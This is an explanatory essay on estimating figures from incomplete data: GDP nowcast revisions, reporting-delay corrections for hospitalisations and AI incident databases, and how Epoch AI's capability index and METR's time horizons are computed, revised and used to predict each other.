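All these errors are measured against the BEA's first estimate, which is itself provisional. On 28 October 2026, Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) reported that GDPNow put growth in third-quarter final private domestic sales at 4.7%. The BEA's first figure was 4.9%, so the nowcast was off by 0.2 points. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the BEA raised its figure to 5.8% four weeks later, a revision more than four times as large as the nowcast error.

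The estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. Economists had expected 3.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). They had little chance of predicting the rest of the increase, because the change in investment came mainly from revised software prices.

The two quarters before that were similar. The BEA first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.0%, which was 0.8 points above the Atlanta Fed's final nowcast. By the time of its third estimate for the second quarter, the BEA had raised the first-quarter figure to 2.5%, which widened the miss to 1.3 points. Second-quarter growth was 1.5% in the first two official estimates and 2.2% in the third, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). GDPNow started that quarter at 3.7%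 and had fallen to 2.5% by 25 June, which was 1 point above the first official estimate but only 0.3 points above the third.

Over these three quarters, the official figure was revised up by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 points after its first publication. The average revision, 0.7 points, is close to GDPNow's long-run average error of 0.77. Three quarters are weak evidence, especially since all the revisions were in the same direction, but they suggest that the first official figure still leaves uncertainty about how fast the economy grew. In the New York Fed's reconstruction, the typical error of its final nowcasts before the pandemic was also larger against the BEA's third estimate (1.4 points) than against the first (1.1 points).

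Revisions are larger for quantities that nobody ever measures. The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustain, and central banks use it to judge whether the economy is overheating. *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) compared estimates made at the time with later estimates for the same quarters. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from estimating a trend at the end of a series, where it is hard to tell a temporary dip from a lasting slowdown. Revisions to the GDP data contributed much less, so better data collection would not have solved the problem. The estimates improved only once data from later quarters made the trend clear.

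### Counting the reports still to come

Epidemiologists usually face a simpler problem, in which the cases have already happened and each will produce a report, but some reports are late. Insurers had the same problem earlier, since they must set aside money for accidents that customers haven't reported yet. Wilsens and colleagues describe the insurers' standard solution, the chain ladder, which uses the past pattern of late claims to scale up recent totals.

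The method starts from a table called a reporting triangle. Each row is a week in which cases occurred, and each column shows how many of their reports arrived after a given delay. In this invented example, week 4 has just ended and no report takes longer than two weeks:

| Week of the cases | Same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Reported so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
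| Week 1 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Week 2 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Week 3 | 27 | 13 | not yet in | 40 | 44 |
| Week 4 | 30 | not yet in | not yet in | 30 | 50 |

In the two complete weeks, 60% of the reports arrived in the same week and 90% by the week after. We can estimate the total for a recent week by dividing the count so far by the share that has usually arrived by now. For week 4, that is 30 / 0.6 = 50, and for week 3 it is 40 / 0.9, or about 44. The raw counts fall for two weeks in a row, but the corrected counts rise in week 4.

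The same division is much less informative when few reports are in. If each case independently has a 60% chance of having been reported by now, and nothing else is known about the total, then 30 reports give a 95% interval of about 40 to 63 for the total. With 3 reports, the best estimate is 5, but the interval is 3 to 11, so the true total could be more than twice the estimate. With no reports, the formula gives zero, although as many as three cases could easily have occurred without being reported yet.

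As counts grow, chance matters less, and most of the remaining risk is that the share of reports that has arrived differs from the usual one. If 3,000 reports are in, the same calculation gives 5,000 cases, with an interval of only about 4,890 to 5,115. But if delays have lengthened and only 50% of reports have arrived, the true total is 6,000. The interval is then much too narrow because it treats the share as known.

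Practical versions let the share vary. Wilsens and colleagues assume that the number of cases in a period follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and that a case has probability p_j of being reported in the j-th period, up to some maximum delay. Both λ and p_j can depend on characteristics such as the region or the day of the week. The method fills the empty cells of the triangle with their expected values, λ × p_j, re-estimates λ and the p_j from the completed table, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. On Argentinian COVID-19 data, the most accurate version used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method, to estimate how cases and delays depended on such characteristics.

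A delay correction estimates how many reports are missing from a count, whereas a factor model estimates a level that counting wouldn't reveal even if every report were in. The correction can scale up the early reports because each is part of the final total. February retail sales are evidence about GDP, but they can't be scaled up to give GDP. However, a factor model can estimate GDP for a quarter before any official figure exists, while a delay correction needs some reports to scale up.

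### How well delay correction worked in Germany

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of delay correction. It evaluated daily nowcasts from eight independent models between 22 November 2021 and 29 April 2022. Academic groups ran six of the models, Germany's public health institute ran one, and the data team of the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung ran one. Each day, the teams estimated the final hospitalisation figures for that day and the 28 days before it, for the whole country, the 16 states and several age groups. The researchers registered their evaluation criteria in advance and scored the nowcasts against the data as they stood on 8 August 2022. Because no team could adjust its answers after seeing the outcome, this is stronger evidence than the usual retrospective test.

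Germany's hospitalisation figures were unusually slow to fill in because each patient was assigned to the date on which the authorities registered the positive test, even if the patient went to hospital two weeks later. The delay therefore included the time it took to become seriously ill as well as the time it took to file the report. Same-day figures contained only 50% to 60% of the eventual total. About 85% had arrived after 14 days, and corrections after 70 days still added more than 3%.

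This mattered because the figures guided policy. From November 2021, Germany tied restrictions to whether the uncorrected same-day values passed thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. Bremen usually received more than 75% of its reports on the same day, while Saxony received less than 50%. A same-day value of 3 would mean a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

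The nowcasts removed much of this distortion. In the researchers' examples, the raw data appeared to be falling when the final figures were not, and the nowcasts showed the actual trend. Most teams' estimates were still slightly too low because they underestimated very long delays. Several models capped reporting delays at about 40 days. More than 3% of the total arrived after day 70, so these models would have missed those cases even if their other estimates had been perfect.

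The teams estimated the number of missing reports fairly well, but almost all the methods gave intervals that were too narrow. Their coverage, the share of cases in which the true value fell inside the interval, was lower than the teams had stated.

On average over all 29 days, the best model corrected for delays of up to 84 days. Like an economist, it also used a related series, the number of confirmed infections, which came in before the hospital reports. For the most recent days, the average of all the submitted nowcasts did best. Averaging may therefore help anyone who has several imperfect methods and no record to choose between them.

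### Delay correction for AI incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that draws largely on news reports. One of its two case studies covers 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. For incidents after 2021, the median delay between the event and its report was one day, but the mean was 17 days because a few reports came very late. Within four months, 97.7% of the reports had arrived.

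The study scaled up the counts for the last four months to allow for missing reports, by as much as fivefold for the latest month. Fivefold looks high, because if half of all incidents are reported within a day, about half or more of a month's incidents should have been reported by the end of that month, and doubling the count should usually be enough. This matters little for the study's main finding about deepfakes, a lasting rise in risk, because the rise began in March 2022, long before the months that needed correcting.

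The other case study, on self-driving cars, is more worrying. The mean delay there was 170 days, but missing incidents were a bigger problem. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based incident database with a nearly complete record. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123. Shifting one series by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, still indistinguishable from chance.

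After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The count in the incident database rose slightly, because the suspension attracted so much press coverage. Scaling up that count for late reports would have made the error larger. A delay correction can account for reports that haven't arrived yet, but most of these collisions were never going to make the news.

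### What these methods depend on

Both kinds of nowcast need data on many repeated events. The New York Fed's model uses more than 450 months of data, going back to 1985. But its pandemic factor covers only seven months, which was too little data to estimate one of the factor's parameters, so the economists had to fix it by hand. Small counts cause similar trouble for delay corrections. In the self-driving data, 57% of months had no incidents, and multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero.

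Delays must also be stable, or at least change predictably. In Germany they tended to get longer when hospitals and health offices were under strain, so a correction based on quieter weeks will be too small just as a wave is building. For example, if the same-day share drops from 60% to 50%, dividing the same-day count by the old 60% gives an estimate 17% too low.

Delays may also differ between kinds of event. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) examines a database of armed conflict and protest in Africa. The database's count for the week of 17 June 2024 rose from 445 events at the end of that month to 870 by December. Events with many deaths entered the database sooner, and events in countries with restrictive governments tended to enter later. An average delay would therefore mislead whenever the mix of events changes. The researchers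 could measure the delays only because they had saved a copy of the database every Sunday for almost a year. The date stamp on each event changes with every edit, so the current version doesn't show when an event first appeared.

Judging a nowcast requires a final true value, and even for hospital counts, researchers must decide when to treat the figures as final. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts to track changes* reuses the German nowcasts but takes its true values from February 2024 data, eighteen months later than the data used in the original comparison. This choice probably makes little difference to the ranking of methods, because only a small share of hospital reports arrives that late. Output gap figures never become final, so economists can only compare one estimate with a later one.

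The methods of measurement and estimation also have to stay the same. A factor model assumes that each series keeps the same relation to the hidden factor, and a delay correction assumes that early and late reports count the same thing. The Atlanta Fed never changes GDPNow's code while a quarter's nowcast is running, so that movements in the nowcast reflect only new data. The New York Fed re-estimates its model's parameters every quarter. These parameter changes, rather than news about the economy, accounted for about 6% of the movement in its nowcasts in 2017 to 2019 and 19% in 2021 and 2022.

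Finally, the people who report the data should have no stake in the result. Razakason and colleagues point out that governments and armed groups may have reasons to hide or exaggerate violence. Dividing by the usual share works only if the missing reports are late rather than withheld. California dealt with this problem by setting a legal deadline for every collision report and penalizing companies that don't comply. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish all their test results.

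## How is a capability level computed from incomplete test results?

A factor model estimates the state of the economy from whichever data series have arrived. A capability index similarly estimates the capabilities of AI models from the available benchmark scores, but most of the scores it could use will never exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four in five were missing.

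Testers usually give strong new models harder tests than older models took, so averaging each model's available scores would be misleading. A model that gets 40% on a hard test may be far better than one that gets 80% on an easy test. The ECI therefore estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability at the same time. METR's time horizon instead measures difficulty separately, as the time a task takes a skilled person.

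### From a score to a capability

The ECI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, so scores also follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the formula to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams.

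Two equally difficult benchmarks can have very different slopes. Epoch AI puts both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same increase takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar strength near its difficulty level, but models pass through its useful range much sooner.

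If we know a benchmark's difficulty and slope, we can solve the formula for capability:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The table shows this calculation for an invented benchmark with α = 0.1 and D = 150. The last two columns show the result if the measured score is off by five percentage points.

| Score | Capability | If the score were 5 points lower | If the score were 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
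| 50% | 150 | 148 | 152 |
| 73% | 160 | 157.5 | 163 |
| 90% | 172 | 167 | 179 |
| 95% | 179 | 172 | no finite value |

At a score of 73%, a five-point error in either direction changes the estimated capability by 2 to 3 points. At a score of 95%, losing five points lowers the estimate by about 7, and gaining five gives a perfect score, for which the formula has no finite answer. At 95% the benchmark is saturated, meaning its curve is so flat that a wide range of capabilities would produce nearly the same score. The curve is also flat near 0%, and a score of 0% has no finite answer either, so we learn as little about current models from a test that is much too hard as from one that is much too easy.

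Real benchmarks behave the same way. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely one score on the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would determine a model's ECI. A score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4, which is about five times the uncertainty.

Scores are often off by five points, even when nobody makes a mistake. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-5's score moved by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. In the middle of a curve with a slope of 0.1, 11 points correspond to more than 4 ECI points. The company that hosts an open model can matter even more. On GPQA Diamond, a test of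 graduate-level science, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Hosts tended to run newer models less well than established ones, so the first results for a new open model are especially doubtful.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Two models with no test in common can be compared if other models' scores link their tests. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, a second model scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. By the formula, the second model is ln(9) / 0.1, or 22 points, above the old one, and the new model is ln(4) / 0.1, or 14 points, above the second. The new model is therefore 36 points above the old one.

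Epoch AI's 2025 data contain a chain of this kind. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score in those data, but it scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder maths test. GPT-4o mini has scores on both, with 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. This link is weak because both of its scores are on flat parts of the curves. The index can still place the models fairly well because many other models and benchmarks also connect them.

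In practice, the slopes and difficulties are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together using least squares. This method finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. They also added a small penalty on large values to keep the estimates from becoming extreme.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, because only C − D matters, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and an ECI of 160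 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one with an ECI of 80.

All the values come from one joint fit, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody tests that model again. If several new models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, the fit may lower the estimated difficulty of that benchmark and the estimated capability of every model tested on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes such shifts as slight. They are likely to be larger at the frontier, because the best models' ECI values depend on the hardest benchmarks, which few models have done well on. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first models to do well on one of them could then be rated too highly until more results come in.

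### Which scores count

Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for errors in the tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets 25%, so the adjustment turns 25% into 0% and 70% into 60%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers. If a perfect model could score only 57%, a raw score of 27% becomes about 47%. Without the adjustment for errors, the formula would treat faulty questions as very hard ones, and a model that had solved every solvable question would still appear to have much room to improve.

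Epoch AI has also tightened its four-score minimum, and now requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90% after the adjustments. A strong new model could have perfect scores on ten old benchmarks and still not qualify. This is reasonable because those scores put hardly any upper limit on its capability. However, a model may now have to wait for an ECI even after it has four scores. Once it qualifies, all its scores enter the fit, including those near 0% or 100%.

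Using a model's highest score on each benchmark can overstate its capability when a run is lucky, but it also avoids marking a model down for a badly configured host, such as those on which GLM-4.6 scored below 40%.

### What the Bayesian version changed

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. A least-squares fit gives one best value for each model's capability, and the analyst must estimate the uncertainty separately. In the original paper, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse and ended the error bar there. This shows how sensitive the fit is to that value, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value is inside the bar.

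The Bayesian version produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which more plausible values appear more often. A model's ECI is the average of its values across the sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison between models as one of the advantages. We can estimate the probability that one model is better than another from the share of sets in which it is ahead. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. If a benchmark is harder than the fit assumed, the estimates for both models that took it rise together, so we may know the gap between them more precisely than either level.

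Each benchmark also now has its own noise level. Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a score is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The curve flattens even faster, however, so the capability estimate still becomes less certain near the ends. For a single benchmark, the approximate standard error of the capability is

2s / (α√(p(1 − p))),

where p is the expected score and s is the noise at a score of 50%. With s = 0.1, which is the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, and α = 0.1, the error is 4 ECI points at a score of 50%, 9 points at 95% and 20 points at 99%.

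The formula also gives a rough width for the intervals. Four such benchmarks with scores near 50% would give a 90% interval almost 7 points wide, and sixteen would give one just over 3 points wide. Actual intervals should be somewhat wider, because the difficulties and slopes are uncertain too. Under the previous method, Epoch AI published 90% intervals of similar size for leading models. OpenAI's o1 had an ECI of 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o1-mini had 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. With intervals this wide, GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 this autumn is weak evidence that Astra was the better model.

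Epoch AI fixes the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150 in every set, so they have no interval. Their uncertainty becomes part of every other model's interval. If the true distance between the two were 10% larger than the fit suggests, a model placed 16 points above GPT-5 should be only about 14.5 points above it. This kind of error grows as the frontier moves away from the reference models, and Epoch AI says it may eventually choose new ones.

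Perfect scores cause a more immediate problem because the Bayesian version describes scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore records a perfect score as 99.9%. In this kind of model, how strongly a score raises the capability estimate depends on ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 4.6 for a score of 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. There is no strong reason to prefer one of these substitutes to another, but Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the switch to the Bayesian version, that the choice affects the index.

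Replacing a perfect score with a fixed value such as 99.9% also ignores the length of the test. A model that gets 95% of questions right on average will get a perfect score on a 40-question test about one time in eight, so recording that score as 99.9% would overstate its ability. Perfect scores will become more common as models improve, so this is a bigger problem for the best models than for the average one.

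The new version still uses only benchmark scores. It doesn't assume that newer models, or models trained with more compute, are better. This keeps the index from assuming the trend that people use it to measure. But when a new model has only a few scores, the index can't use the model's release date or its developer's record to narrow the estimate.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins by measuring how long its tasks take people. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no time from a successful attempt, a researcher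 usually estimates the task's length.

Both kinds of task length are rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The people METR hires have less background knowledge than employees who do such work every day. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or an outside contractor two hours, and someone who already knows the project might be much faster.

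METR then runs the AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR chooses h and β to fit the model's successes and failures. This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty, except that each AI model has its own slope. METR also doesn't have to infer difficulty from AI scores. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation many times with groups, tasks and attempts drawn at random from the original data.

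When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's corrected 50% time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The two figures imply a shallow slope β of about 0.6, so the predicted chance of success on a 24-hour task is still 40%. A shallow slope also makes the time horizon sensitive to small changes in success rates. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded five percentage points more often on tasks of around 12 hours, with the same slope, its time horizon would have been about 40% longer.

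A 50% time horizon describes average success across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from even. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such a model the same kind of two-hour job every day may therefore find it very reliable or nearly useless.

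The measurement is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR noted at the time that it had measured human times for only five of those 31. No task was longer than 30 hours. The curve for a model with a 12-hour time horizon therefore depends heavily on shorter tasks and on the shape assumed for it.

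Noise in the task lengths adds an upward bias. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose lengths were overestimated by chance, and a model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did. For this reason, METR considers the lengths of most of its longest tasks likely to be overestimates.

### How much the time horizons have changed

The larger suite of January 2026 changed many of the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and modified 53, because some of the old ones were confusing, scored incorrectly or easy to cheat on. It also moved to new testing software. These are the 50% time horizons before and after:

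| Model | Earlier suite | Larger suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models hadn't changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to the software. Adding more long tasks made the estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

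Most of the new figures were inside the old confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring, because the intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The suite kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, though METR had modified some of them, so the estimates should have changed much less than the intervals allow. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the time horizon now measures a slightly different thing.

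The next revision, on 3 March, corrected an error in METR's calculation. The calculation used a common technique called regularization to penalize steep slopes, but the penalty was too strong. It made every curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% time horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell by 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 12.

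METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would have mattered. Opus 4.6 was the best test case because it was the strongest model measured at the time, and so the closest to the limit of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected calculation | 12.0 hours |
| Treating all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
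| Using only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour result is the strangest of these because the model's time horizon fell by a quarter even though its test results improved, with a few failures on short tasks changed to successes. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve much shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks, where there is little data to correct it. METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%.

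The fall to 7.2 hours came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research, so five tasks out of 228 could change the headline figure by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimization problems, which are common in RE-Bench.

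Almost all these alternatives give lower figures, which suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low. They don't rule out a higher value, because METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Even the lowest figure in the table is at the lower bound of METR's 95% confidence interval. The noise adjustment is especially uncertain, since METR couldn't rule out that the correct adjustment was zero.

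The 80% time horizon has the same problem. It is closer to the task lengths for which METR has plenty of data, but for Opus 4.6 it varied by a factor of two across the alternative curves, compared with about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon. The two also tend to move in opposite directions, because a steeper curve lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon. A claim that one model has overtaken another is more convincing if it is true at both levels.

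Scoring rules can matter more than any of this, as the range from about 11 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really one number and say they chose a single scale for simplicity. The scale still captures most, but not all, of the differences between models. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

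Some of the remaining differences follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. If so, the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking, since adding coding tests would help Claude. The effect would be strongest for a new model with few results.

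Epoch AI has responded by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests. The indices show which models are relatively strong in a field, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Epoch AI adjusts each one to the same scale as the general index.

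A single scale fits humans much worse than it fits AI models. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have shown the reverse pattern. One scale can't put these benchmarks in the right order of difficulty for both groups, and the ECI's difficulties describe what is hard for AI models. This limitation is tolerable in a nowcast of how a new model compares with earlier ones, but saying that AI has reached a "human level" on the ECI would mean very little.

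### A scale without a natural unit

Lewis's objection, that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, applies to the ECI even if one number is enough to rank the models. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape. If we replaced each capability C with 2^(C/10) and changed the shape of the curves to match, every predicted score and ranking would stay the same, but a steady gain of 10 points a year would become a yearly doubling.

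We can't tell from the data which version is right. There is also no strong reason to expect chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks to have curves of the same shape, and many benchmarks have too few scores to check. Epoch AI partly concedes this in its FAQ, where it warns that other things we care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

The distances between models on a capability scale can be unreliable even when the ranking is stable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast AI prices are falling after adjusting for quality, using a capability scale built from benchmark scores in much the same way as the ECI. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, hardly affected the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it changed the spacing between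 models, which moved the estimated price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

Some nowcasts don't depend on the distances between capability levels. Stretching parts of the scale doesn't change a prediction that the best public model would score about 60% on a benchmark, or a judgment that one model is probably better than another. It can change claims about speed, such as the claim that progress this year was twice as fast as last year, so these need support from a measure with a different scale.

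The time horizon is easier to explain because its unit is familiar. But METR says that how long a task takes people is a very imperfect proxy for how difficult it is for an AI model, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work. A 12-hour time horizon is therefore as specific to METR's tasks as an ECI score is to Epoch AI's benchmarks.

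### Tests and real work

Both measures also depend on tests that are tidier than most jobs. METR's tasks have complete instructions and don't require the model to deal with other people. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A program can pass every automatic test and still be so badly documented or organized that a colleague would have to rewrite it.

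Epoch AI's test on its own work tasks is also good evidence that leading the index doesn't by itself make a model a substitute for a skilled employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that all six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of the standard. The tasks came from a single research institute, so the result may not apply to other workplaces.

Developers can widen this gap by optimizing their models for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI may overestimate some models as a result. One remedy is to include benchmarks that resemble paid work. The ECI already includes several, such as GDPval, which uses tasks from a range of occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. A model that improved only on exam questions would do less well on these, so its ECI would rise more slowly.

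A workplace test can't show which of six models came closest to its standard if none of them reached it, just as a benchmark can't rank models that all score 0%. To track progress at the frontier, testers would need to give partial credit or include easier jobs that some models can already do well.

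## How well can a missing evaluation result be predicted?

A new model often has benchmark scores weeks before METR publishes its time horizon. Benchmark scores and time horizons have risen together, so we can use the scores to predict the time horizon. A prediction of an unpublished figure from related published ones is called a bridge estimate.

The usual method fits a straight line between a capability score C, such as the ECI, and the logarithm of the time horizon h:

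ln h = a + b × C

We fit a and b using the AI models that have both measures, then insert the new model's C. The formula uses a logarithm because a given gain in capability score has tended to multiply the time horizon rather than add a fixed number of hours.

The ECI's two reference models are enough to roughly predict a model's time horizon from its ECI. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's corrected time horizons as 11 minutes for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (ECI 130) and 203 minutes for GPT-5 (ECI 150). If time horizon grows exponentially with ECI, these two points imply that it increases by about 15% per ECI point and doubles every 4.8 points. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3-Codex an ECI of 156.2, so its predicted time horizon is 8.3 hours, compared with METR's corrected figure of 5.8 hours.

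The ECI itself is uncertain. Its interval for GPT-5.3-Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a range of 5.8 to 13.6 hours on the same line. Even if the line is exactly right, the predicted hours therefore vary by more than a factor of two.

An index still does better than a single benchmark. Donahue reports that in the original test by Ho and colleagues, a line of this kind explained 85% of the variation in held-out time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks.

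### Three predictions from December 2025

In December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict the time horizons of three new models. According to Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon*, the predictions were 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's corrected figures, in the same order, are 3.7, 5.9 and 4.9 hours. Gemini 3 Pro was predicted to have the longest time horizon of the three but had the shortest, and the other two models' time horizons were each more than two hours longer than predicted.

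The fit behind these predictions had an R² of 0.92, meaning that the line accounted for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This makes the predictions sound more accurate than they are, because the time horizons in such a fit range widely, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to several hours for other models. Across the 19 models in Donahue's table, an R² of 0.92 would still leave a typical error of a factor of 1.6, which is about how far off Epoch AI's three predictions were. A line that very reliably separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 can still be nearly useless for ranking three models released within a month of each other.

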